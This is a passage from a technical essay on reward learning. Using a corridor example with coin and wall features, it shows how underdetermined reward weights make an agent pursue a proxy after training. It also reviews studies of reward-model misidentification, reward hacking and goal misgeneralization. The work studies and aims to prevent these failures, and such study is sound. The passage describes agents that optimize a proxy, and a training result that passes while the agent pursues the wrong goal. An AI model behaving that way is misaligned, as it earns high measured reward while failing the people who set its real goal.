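ŵ = (s/2) · (1, 1) + (δ/2) · (1, −1)

where s is the sum of the two weights and δ is the coin weight minus the wall weight. The data fix s at 1 and leave δ free. The true weights have δ = 1, and weights that value only the wall have δ = −1.

The span also determines which predictions the data support. If a new feature vector lies within the span, all perfectly fitting weights predict the same reward for it. The vector (1, 0), which the agent encounters when it reaches a coin in cell 1, lies outside the span, so perfectly fitting weights can predict any reward for it.

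A similar gap appears when two rewards are only partly correlated. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation with a known proxy on the steps that a reference policy takes. On steps that the reference policy never takes, the correlation doesn't limit the true reward, which could be arbitrarily low.

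### The minimum-norm solution

A learning algorithm still has to return one set of weights. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights repeatedly in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. For the example (1, 1), with step size h, the update is

ŵ ← ŵ + 2h · (1 − ŵ_coin − ŵ_wall) · (1, 1)

Both weights always change by the same amount. If they start at zero and h = 0.1, they become (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), then (0.392, 0.392), and approach (0.5, 0.5).

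This is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a brief proof. Each update adds a multiple of an observed feature vector, so weights that start at zero never leave the span of the data. Any other perfect fit equals the one in the span plus some vector z at right angles to the span, so by Pythagoras the other fit's squared length is greater by ‖z‖². In the corridor, (0.5, 0.5) has a squared length of 0.5, compared with 1 for (1, 0) or (0, 1).

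*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) stresses that the span of the observed feature vectors contains only one perfect fit, whichever algorithm finds it. Any method that builds its weights entirely from those vectors and fits the data perfectly must therefore arrive at the equal split, even if it doesn't use gradient descent.

### The effect of feature magnitude

The split is equal only because both features have the same size. Suppose the wall feature takes the value k instead of 1 when the agent enters cell 5. The true weights are still (1, 0), but the labelled example is now (1, k) with reward 1, and the weights fit if ŵ_coin + k · ŵ_wall = 1. The minimum-norm solution must be a multiple of (1, k), which gives

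ŵ = (1, k) / (1 + k²)

The predicted reward for the coin alone is 1/(1 + k²). For the wall alone, it is the wall weight times k, which equals k²/(1 + k²).

| Size of wall feature, k | Coin weight | Wall weight | Predicted reward, coin alone | Predicted reward, wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

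Because the wall feature is k times as large as the coin feature, each update changes the wall weight k times as much as the coin weight, and each unit of wall weight adds k times as much to the predicted reward. The reward the agent attributes to the wall therefore grows k² times as fast as the reward it attributes to the coin.

Duplicating a feature has the same effect as making it larger. If four features of size 1 mark the wall and one marks the coin, the minimum-norm solution gives each of the five a weight of 0.2. The four wall features together then predict a reward of 0.8, as one feature of size 2 would. For this reason, a wall that covers many pixels in an image might receive more of the predicted reward than a small coin.

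A designer could rescale the features to the same size before fitting. This would remove the larger feature's advantage, but the fit would then split the weight equally between the two, which is still wrong. Rescaling, by any amount, gives the agent no information about which feature carries the reward.

### Penalties and starting points

Designers often add a penalty on large weights to the squared error. In ridge regression, the penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. With one labelled example (1, k), the solution is (1, k)/(1 + k² + λ), which is the minimum-norm solution scaled down. The ratio of the two weights does not depend on λ.

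Without a penalty, the final weights depend on the starting weights. When k = 1, every update adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at (0.4, 0) end at (0.7, 0.3). Weights that start at (0, 1), perhaps because an earlier task rewarded reaching walls, already fit the data perfectly, so they never change. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the general case, in which the part of the weights that the data cannot affect keeps its starting value under gradient descent.

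A ridge penalty eventually removes this dependence. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent with a small ridge penalty ends close to the minimum-norm solution from any starting point. But this can take a long time. With h = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the prediction error falls below 1% of its initial value in about ten steps, whereas the initial difference between the weights takes about 3,500 steps to halve. An agent that stops training once its error is small will keep most of that difference. If the penalty pulls the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, the fitted weights permanently keep the difference between the guessed weights.

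A sparse penalty, also called L1 or the lasso, penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to zero. It cannot pick out the single feature that matters here, because when k = 1, (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of the two have the same absolute sum. It does rule out weights such as (−1, 2), whose absolute sum is 3. Tibshirani shows more generally that all lasso solutions to a problem make the same predictions on the training data, and that no two give the same feature weights of opposite sign, but they can disagree about which features have a weight of zero. In one of his examples, two algorithms solved the same problem, and only one gave the fourth feature any weight.

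When k = 2, the weights (0, 0.5) fit the data with an absolute sum of 0.5, half that of (1, 0), so a small sparse penalty assigns practically all the reward to the wall. The same happens whenever k exceeds 1, even slightly. At k = 1.01, the minimum-norm solution assigns 50.5% of the reward to the wall, whereas a small sparse penalty still assigns nearly all of it.

According to *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), strictly convex penalties such as ridge tend to give correlated features similar weights, while the L1 penalty does not. The elastic net combines the ridge and L1 penalties, and *A Component Lasso* (2013) notes that it gives identical features equal weights, so in the corridor it again splits the weight equally.

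The table compares the reward that each method predicts for the wall alone, where the correct answer is always 0.

| Method | Wall feature of size 1 | Wall feature of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent from (0.4, 0) | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.784 |
| Sparse penalty, very small | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |

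The structure of the model can have the same effect as a penalty. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a product of several trainable numbers. The predictions are still linear in the features, but training follows a different path. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the scale of the starting values determines which perfect fit gradient descent reaches in these models. In regression, very large starting values lead to the ridge-like solution, and extremely small ones lead to the sparse solution (*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, 2020).

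This happens because each weight in such a network grows at a rate that depends on its current size, so a weight that gets ahead early pulls further ahead. If the weights start close to zero and the wall feature is twice the size of the coin feature, the wall weight accounts for nearly all the reward before the coin weight has grown noticeably. The wall's share of the reward would rise from 0.8 towards 1 as the starting values shrink, even though the data and the training error stay the same.

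### What makes a feature easier to learn

Researchers often explain such failures by saying that the proxy was easier to learn than the goal. In the corridor, "easier" can have several precise meanings. For gradient descent from zero, the easier feature is the one with the greater size or the most copies, and its advantage is only partial. Under a sparse penalty, the larger feature gets all the weight. If the weights do not start at zero, the easier feature may be the one with the higher starting weight.

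In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied a similar idea in classification. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features and made one more available by enlarging it. When both features were 90% predictive, networks with nonlinear units relied more on the larger one. If it was large enough, they relied on it even when it was the less predictive of the two. Deeper networks were more biased towards the larger feature. An image classifier also favoured whichever of two coloured shapes covered more pixels.

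Linear models in the same experiments were almost unbiased, unlike the one in the calculation above, because Hermann and colleagues' features were only partly correlated. If each feature sometimes varies without the other, a single set of weights fits best, and doubling a feature's size halves its weight without changing the predictions. Size affects how much a linear model relies on a feature when several sets of weights fit the data equally well, as in the corridor. In nonlinear networks, size can matter even when the other feature is more predictive.

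Frequency may matter too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, most of which share a misleading feature. The networks learn the directions of the larger clusters first, and these directions keep more influence after training if the examples within each cluster vary. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, a cluster with a share p of the data gets a weight of p/(v + p), where v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the data has a weight of 0.47 and one holding 5% has a weight of 0.09. With v = 0.001, both weights are close to 1. Hermann and colleagues assumed a small variance in their theoretical analysis, so it would not have shown this effect.

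### More data, lower loss and perfect returns

Collecting more labelled data in the same corridor would not determine the two weights separately, because a thousand more steps into cell 5 would only repeat the equation ŵ_coin + ŵ_wall = 1.

The same is true when rewards are noisy, although more data then improves part of the estimate. Suppose the agent starts with an independent Gaussian prior on each weight, with variance 1, and the noise in each reward also has variance 1. Initially, the sum of the weights and the difference between them both have variance 2. After a hundred steps into cell 5, the variance of the sum has fallen to about 0.01, but the variance of the difference is still 2 and would remain so after a million steps. The agent becomes almost certain of the sum, which it needs in training, but learns nothing about how the reward is divided between the coin and the wall.

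The training loss can't be used to choose between the possible weights either, because it is zero for every pair that adds up to 1. Testing on held-out data from the same layouts doesn't help, because the data contain the same two feature vectors.

The agent's training returns also cannot show which weights it has learned. Because the two entries of ψ are equal in the training layout, a policy's value is the sum of the weights multiplied by either entry. All perfectly fitting weights therefore assign every policy its correct value, and an agent using GPI goes straight to the coin. Even an agent with weights (−1, 2) earns the highest possible return in training. Its behaviour changes only in layouts where the two features do not always occur together.

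### Evidence from learned reward models

The corridor agent fits its weights to rewards it observes. In many applications nobody can write down a reward function, so engineers train a reward model on human judgements and use its output as the reward for reinforcement learning. These models provide evidence about what happens when larger systems learn rewards from correlated features.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of this problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding various amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 128 and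 64 units, learned a reward function from these preferences. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded at the real task.

Reward models trained on 52,326 preferences picked the better trajectory in 93% to 98% of unseen pairs. But policies trained on those reward models succeeded much less often than policies trained on the true reward.

| Task | 780 preferences | 7,140 preferences | 52,326 preferences | True reward |
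|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.057 | 0.437 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the failing policy trained on it a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimization did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, for example, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

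The feeding task closely resembles the corridor. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where the signed difference in position changes with the distance. The reward model relied on the signed difference, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. More data did help here, probably because some of the random trajectories went past the mouth and so separated the two quantities.

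In the reaching task, the model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the model gave it a small positive weight. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast, which made the speed feature so large that even a small weight produced a high score. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading signed difference was an input to the true reward.

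The scratching task fits the two-feature model less well. Its reward depends on a complicated combination of contact, movement and force, which the network failed to learn even without distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature indicating that the robot had scratched successfully. The network's failure seems to come more from missing features than from dividing the reward between two correlated ones.

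Later studies controlled the correlation more tightly. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading features. In some, the agent carried a glass of water that rippled as it moved, so if it walked directly to the goal, the water became calm just as it arrived and stopped. In others, the goal had a misleading position or colour in 90% of training layouts. Chen and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and found that its average score depended mainly on how many runs learned the wrong goal. In one task, where the agent had to cross a row of lava, the standard method had a mean return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. One would expect this if the data did not determine the goal and each run learned one by chance, although a random seed affects more than the starting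 weights.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. When the colours were swapped, a standard reward model's accuracy on the pick-up task fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with a list of object properties as input, and from 0.83 to 0.17 with an image as input. An equal split between size and colour would produce an accuracy near 0.5, and an accuracy far below 0.5 means that the model mostly followed colour. But the results varied widely between tasks. With object properties as input, accuracy on the pushing task hardly fell, which the magnitude of the features alone cannot easily explain.

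Hwang and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using a standard model trained on two tasks at once. Increasing the preferences from 200 to 2,000 per task raised its accuracy on colour-swapped picking only from 0.57 to 0.69. This is a weaker test of the corridor argument than it seems, because the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, so the combined data contained some evidence that colour didn't determine the preference. Their own method added a written reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the model to base its preference on that reason. This model's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.91 over the same range. With 1,000 preferences per task, it still reached 0.78 when only a quarter of them came with reasons.

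The same problem affects reward models for language models, where longer answers are often better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) connects Tien and colleagues' findings to studies in which lengthening a response raised its score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length and style as factors that should not affect the reward, and trains the model to filter them out. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trains reward models only on internal variables from which it has removed the bias. Such methods need a way to decide which factors are irrelevant. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* describes one, which is to assume that any feature of a response that does not depend on the prompt is spurious. The equivalent in the corridor would be a rule that walls never matter, which would give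 the right weights but would come from the designer and not from the data.

Preferences differ from observed rewards in several ways. The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A at

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R is the total reward of a trajectory. Only differences in total reward affect this probability. If a person compares a walk that reaches cell 5 with one that does not, the totals (ignoring discounting) differ by ŵ_coin + k · ŵ_wall, so preferences leave the division between coin and wall just as open as rewards do. They also leave the scale open. If the person always prefers the walk that reaches the coin, larger weights always fit a little better, and there is no finite best fit. Gradient descent from zero still moves along (1, k), so the wall's share of the predicted reward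 is k²/(1 + k²), as before.

Tien and colleagues also distinguish their work from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent receives the correct reward throughout training, because they trained their policies on a reward that was already wrong. The corridor agent resembles both cases because it receives correct rewards but acts on an explicit estimate of them. The evidence from reward models does not by itself show that a network that learns actions directly from rewards divides the reward between correlated features in the same way.

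## Predicting what the agent does when the features separate

Suppose the agent fitted its weights while the wall feature was twice the size of the coin feature, as in one of the cases above. It then predicts a reward of 0.2 for the coin alone and 0.8 for the wall alone, which we call the credits of the coin and the wall. If each feature again counts as 1 on arrival, the fitted weights are ŵ = (0.2, 0.8), while the true weights are still (1, 0).

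### The choice in cell 3

The coin now lies in cell 1, and the agent starts in cell 3, two steps from either end.

| Policy | Successor features | Value by fitted weights | Value by true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | (0.9, 0) | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Always right | (0, 0.9) | 0.72 | 0 |

The agent goes right, reaches the wall on its second step and earns 0, when it could have earned 0.9. Its predictions are all correct, including the prediction that it will miss the coin. If the true weights replaced ŵ, the same stored policies would take it straight to the coin. The agent therefore meets Shah and colleagues' condition that it be capable of the intended task in the new setting.

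In this corridor, the agent goes to the wall even when it starts closer to the coin. From cell 2, the coin is one step away and worth 0.2 to the agent, while the wall is three steps away and worth 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648. The agent therefore walks away from the coin and toward the wall.

### When the agent takes the coin

In a longer corridor, the agent would sometimes take the coin. Let the coin be d_c steps away with credit c, and the wall d_w steps away with credit v. Both credits are positive, and the episode ends at whichever the agent reaches first. The agent prefers the coin if

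c · γ^(d_c − 1) > v · γ^(d_w − 1)

Dividing and taking logarithms gives the switching rule:

d_w − d_c > ln(v/c) / ln(1/γ)

With credits of 0.2 and 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.386/0.105, or 13.2. Since steps are whole numbers, the agent takes the coin only if the coin is at least 14 steps nearer than the wall. The shortest corridor where this can happen has 17 cells, with the agent starting in cell 2.

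The credits come from the fit, so the threshold depends on the size of the wall feature during training.

| Size of wall feature | Coin credit | Wall credit | The agent takes the coin if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | the wall is not nearer by more than 13.2 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the coin is nearer |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | the coin is nearer by more than 13.2 steps |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | the coin is nearer by more than 20.9 steps |

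The model therefore predicts graded preferences. An agent that gives the coin and the proxy equal credit goes to whichever is nearer, so over many layouts it will appear to have two goals. For the agent to pursue only the proxy, whatever the distances, the coin's credit must be zero or less, which a sparse penalty can produce. An experimenter who tests only one layout could see an agent with the same weights go to either the coin or the proxy, depending on the layout chosen.

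An agent that ranks the two features correctly can still make mistakes. With credits of 0.6 for the coin and 0.4 for the wall, it chooses the wall whenever the wall is at least four steps nearer than the coin. This can't happen in a corridor of five cells, but in one of seven it happens from cell 6, where the coin is worth 0.394 to the agent and the wall 0.4. The problem matters for the method in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, which adjusts the task vector so that states with high reward keep a higher predicted reward than the rest. The paper presents the link between reward rankings and good behaviour as an empirical observation, and the seven-cell corridor is a small case where it doesn't hold.

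The threshold also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With credits of 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold is 2 steps when γ = 0.5 and about 138 steps when γ = 0.99. With these weights, a short-sighted agent will pick up a coin beside it, while a far-sighted one will cross a large map to reach the wall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from experiments with imperfect reward functions, where optimizing them did less harm when the agent was short-sighted.

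### Splitting regret into two parts

Let ψ* be the successor features, from the starting state, of a policy that is best by the true weights, and let ψ be those of the agent's own policy. Regret is the difference in true value:

regret = w · ψ* − w · ψ = w · (ψ* − ψ)

Adding and subtracting ŵ · (ψ* − ψ) gives

regret = (w − ŵ) · (ψ* − ψ) + ŵ · (ψ* − ψ)

The first part is the goal term. It is large when the agent's weights are wrong about exactly those features that the two policies collect in different amounts. The second part is the advantage of the intended policy over the agent's policy, as judged by the agent's own weights. It cannot exceed the competence gap, because the competence gap compares the agent's policy with the best of all policies by those weights, and the intended policy is only one of them. Hence

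regret ≤ goal term + competence gap

In cell 3, w − ŵ = (0.8, −0.8) and ψ* − ψ = (0.9, −0.9), so the goal term is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44. The second part is 0.18 − 0.72 = −0.54. They add up to 0.9, the regret found above. The competence gap is 0, since no policy scores higher than "always right" under the fitted weights. The bound of 1.44 exceeds the true regret by 0.54 because the walk to the coin scores 0.54 lower than the agent's own plan under those weights.

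An agent that has the true weights but paces forever between cells 3 and 4 also has a regret of 0.9. Its goal term is 0, so the competence gap accounts for all of that regret. The gridworld test of Langosco and colleagues separates the same two kinds of failure.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* proves a related bound by the same step of adding and subtracting. It assumes that the agent's policy is optimal for the fitted reward, which sets the competence gap to zero. It then bounds the goal term by the total difference in discounted visits between the two policies, multiplied by the largest error in the fitted reward at any state. From cell 3, the visits differ by 3.8 in total and the largest error is 0.8, so this bound is 3.04. It is looser because it multiplies every difference in visits by the largest error, although half of the difference in the corridor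 falls on empty cells.

The paper also points out that regret is zero when the fitted reward is correct, or when the agent's policy visits the same states as the best policy even though the fitted reward is wrong. The training corridor is an example of the second case.

### Why training reveals only the competence gap

With the coin in cell 5, the two features always arrive together. Every policy collects them in equal amounts, so ψ* − ψ has the form (x, x), and

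(0.8, −0.8) · (x, x) = 0

The goal term is zero for every policy. The same holds for any number of features if the weights fit perfectly, because the error w − ŵ is then at right angles to all the labelled feature vectors, and the successor features in the training layout are sums of those vectors. In that layout, w and ŵ therefore give every policy the same value, so regret is exactly the competence gap.

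This condition is stronger than the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for a non-distinguishing situation, which concerns only optimal policies. Their condition allows suboptimal policies to score differently under the two goals.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma that states the danger more generally. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal is very bad for the first. An agent that capably pursues the second goal everywhere behaves optimally for the first goal in training, so a procedure that may return any capable agent may return this one. The lemma shows only that this outcome is possible. The corridor example adds a reason to expect it, because there the fitting rule and the feature sizes determine which goal the agent acquires.

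The goal term need not be exactly zero for this to happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem for the case where returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training situations distinguish the two goals, and training stops within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training but pursues the proxy optimally afterwards, losing substantial true return. Suppose one training episode in a hundred starts in cell 3 with the coin in cell 1. A policy of always walking right loses 0.9 in that episode and nothing in the others, an average of 0.009, so it would pass training with ε = 0.01.

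### More skill, lower return

In the examples so far the agent has always carried out its plan perfectly. Now suppose it is clumsy, so that each step goes towards the wall with probability q and away from it otherwise. Starting from cell 3, its expected return with the coin at the wall is

γq² / (1 − 2q(1 − q)γ²)

The numerator is the value of two steps right in a row, and the denominator accounts for the times the agent steps away from cell 3 and then back. With the coin in cell 1, the return has (1 − q)² in place of q².

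| Chance of a step towards the wall, q | Return in training | Return, coin moved | Competence gap, coin moved | Goal term, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.720 |
| 0.75 | 0.727 | 0.081 | 0.122 | 1.237 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |

As the agent becomes more skilled, its return in training more than doubles, while its return with the coin moved falls to zero. At q = 0.5 it wanders at random and finds the coin by accident half the time, but with practice it stops doing so. The competence gap shrinks by 0.342, but the goal term grows by 0.72, so regret rises from 0.522 to 0.9.

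The return falls no lower than 0 only because the wall's true weight is 0. If the true weights had been (2, −1), each arrival at cell 5 would still have given a reward of 1. The training data would have been the same, so the agent would have learned the same ŵ and behaved the same way. With the coin moved, its return would have been 0.378 at q = 0.5, −0.566 at q = 0.75 and −0.9 at q = 1.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make the argument for an agent that plans using two learned models, a transition model that predicts the next state and a reward model that predicts the reward. Improving the transition model would normally make the agent less likely to act incompetently in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, they argue, this improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would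 plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Measures that usually improve generalization might then have no effect or be harmful.

Their argument is about better predictions, while the table varies how well the agent executes its plan, but the corridor can also show the effect of predictions. If the agent wrongly believes that the way from cell 3 to cell 4 is blocked, it values going right at 0 and left at 0.18, so it walks left and earns 0.9. If someone corrects the belief, it walks right and earns nothing.

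### Sudden changes

Skill can also change which goal the agent pursues, even though its weights stay the same. Take a corridor of 13 cells with the agent in cell 2, the coin in cell 1 and the wall 11 steps away. This time, clumsiness means each step succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The delay from failed steps lowers the value of a long walk more than that of a short one, so a clumsy agent is more willing to settle for the coin beside it. In the last column, the coin is back at the wall.

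| Chance that a step succeeds, p | Destination, coin in cell 1 | Return, coin in cell 1 | Return in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | coin | 0.909 | 0.122 |
| 0.7 | coin | 0.959 | 0.220 |
| 0.8 | wall | 0 | 0.266 |
| 1 | wall | 0 | 0.349 |

The switch comes just below p = 0.75. Up to that point, more skill raises the return under both layouts. Beyond it, the return with the coin moved drops from about 0.97 to 0, while the return in training keeps rising smoothly.

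Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found drops of this kind in larger simulations. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed reward functions for traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and varied the network size. In five of the nine, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars, and the true aim was to keep journeys short. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

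Unlike the corridor agent, these agents received the wrong reward from the start. The difference matters little for the effect of skill, because in both cases a capable agent optimizes for the wrong weights.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why true return can rise at first and then fall. They write return as the inner product of the rewards and the discounted frequencies of each state and action, much as ψ · w is the inner product of successor features and reward weights. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. An optimizer starting inside this shape moves in the direction of the proxy reward, which also increases true return if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the optimizer reaches a side, it has to move along that side, which may reduce true return.

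In the five-cell corridor, with the coin in cell 1 and the agent in cell 3, the achievable successor features form the triangle described earlier, whose long side runs from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9). The random walk's successor features are (0.378, 0.378), inside the triangle. An optimizer that starts there and moves in the direction of ŵ = (0.2, 0.8) reaches the long side at about (0.407, 0.493), with slightly more of the coin than before. It then moves along that side to (0, 0.9) and loses the coin entirely. If ŵ gave the coin more weight than the other feature, the optimizer would end at (0.9, 0), the best possible result. From cell 3, the outcome switches between these two endpoints when the angle between w and ŵ passes 45 degrees.

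### When more skill still helps

Skill at the wrong goal does not always reduce the true return. Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in small environments. As the agent optimized the proxy, true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. In the rest, it never fell, even when the agent optimized the proxy fully.

Skill does no harm if the coin lies on the way to the wall. Suppose the coin is in cell 4, the agent picks it up in passing, and the episode ends only at cell 1 or cell 5. Starting from cell 3, the clumsy agent from the first skill table then earns 0.627 at q = 0.5, 0.884 at q = 0.75 and 1 at q = 1. Its weights are as wrong as before, but its route to the wall now passes through the coin's cell.

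Pan and colleagues describe a case like this in the game Riverraid. They rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better. They shot less, but they survived much longer and scored points for each checkpoint they passed.

Ngo and colleagues describe a mixed case, taken from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to collect them. When keys later outnumbered boxes, it kept collecting keys, most of which it couldn't use. Its skill at collecting keys still gets it the ones it needs, so the wrong goal probably mainly wastes time here.

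Skill can also raise the average return if the coin is still at the wall often enough. When the coin is equally likely to be at either end, the average return from cell 3 is 0.378 at q = 0.5, 0.404 at q = 0.75 and 0.45 at q = 1. An agent with the true weights would get 0.9. The fully skilled agent does better than the random walk as long as the coin has moved in fewer than 58% of episodes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a comparison of this kind to define reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the steps that some base policy takes, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. With the random walk as the base policy, the correlation between fitted and true rewards is 0.60 when the coin is equally often at either end, and going to the wall is not hacking by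 this definition. When the coin is always in cell 1, the correlation is 0.12 and the same behaviour is hacking.

Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain from such a proxy. Let r be the correlation, and let G be the average proxy reward of the new policy, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's visits have shifted from those of the base policy. Rearranged, their bound guarantees an improvement in true reward whenever

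G > √(1 − r²) · √χ²

G can never exceed √χ², so whether the condition holds depends on how much of the change in behaviour goes into raising the proxy. To meet it, G must reach 44% of that maximum when r = 0.9 and 87% when r = 0.5.

The theorem applies only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy visits. If the base policy is a random walk in the training corridor, the fitted and true rewards have a correlation of exactly 1, which is the best possible case. But that walk never encounters a coin in cell 1, so the theorem does not cover the states where the features separate.

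The skill tables also rest on the assumption that a more capable agent pursues its goal more consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave each model the same question many times and split its error into bias, the part that recurs in every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, where success means reaching the coin, failures become less random and more systematic as skill increases, with variance falling from 50% of the error at q = 0.5 to 10% at q = 0.75 and zero at q = 1.

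The language models did not always follow this pattern. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell with size, as in the corridor. On the hardest questions it rose, though the trend was noisy. In every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini from 2025, variance made up more of the error the longer the model reasoned or acted. The benchmarks mostly had fixed correct answers and did not separate a goal from a proxy, so they do not test the corridor's prediction directly. The results do suggest that on long and difficult tasks, greater capability may not bring the consistency that makes a wrong goal so harmful in the corridor.

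## Choosing training data that determine the reward weights

The corridor agent walks to the wall because its labelled data did not determine the reward weights along one direction. A designer who can choose the labelled data can prevent this before training. The data only need to determine the comparisons that the agent will have to make, not every weight.

### Which choices the data settle

Let ψ_A and ψ_B be the successor features of two courses of action from the same state. The agent prefers A if (ψ_A − ψ_B) · ŵ is positive. Suppose the difference is a combination of labelled feature vectors:

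ψ_A − ψ_B = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + cₙφₙ

Weights that fit the data perfectly satisfy φᵢ · ŵ = rᵢ for every example, so

(ψ_A − ψ_B) · ŵ = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

The data determine the choice between A and B exactly when the difference between their ψ vectors lies in the span of the labelled feature vectors. In that case, the difference in value is a linear combination of observed rewards, so all perfectly fitting weights lead to the same choice. Otherwise, the difference between the ψ vectors has a nonzero component z orthogonal to every labelled vector. Adding t · z to perfectly fitting weights ŵ keeps the fit perfect and changes the predicted difference in value by t‖z‖², so some perfect fits rank A higher and others rank B higher.

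In the corridor, with the coin in cell 1 and the agent in cell 3, the difference between walking left and walking right is (0.9, 0) − (0, 0.9) = (0.9, −0.9). The labelled data contain only the direction (1, 1), which is orthogonal to this difference because (0.9, −0.9) · (1, 1) = 0. The data therefore don't determine whether walking left or right earns more reward.

One separating example is enough to settle it. If the agent once reaches the coin in cell 1 and receives a reward of 1, the labelled data also contain (1, 0), and

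(0.9, −0.9) = 1.8 · (1, 0) − 0.9 · (1, 1)

The value difference is then 1.8 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in favour of the coin. An example in which the agent reaches the wall without the coin and receives a reward of 0 would work equally well.

With more features, the data can determine which way the agent goes without determining the weights. Suppose a bell rings whenever the agent reaches either end of the corridor, and a third feature records the bell. If the labelled data come only from layouts with the coin in cell 1, they contain (1, 0, 1) with reward 1 and (0, 1, 1) with reward 0. The true weights (1, 0, 0) fit these data, but so do (0, −1, 1), which ignore the coin, reward the bell and penalize the wall. From cell 3, the difference in successor features is (0.9, −0.9, 0), which is 0.9 times the first vector minus 0.9 times the second, so the agent goes to the coin under any weights that fit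 the data. When the coin is at the wall, however, the true weights predict a reward of 1 and the other weights predict 0.

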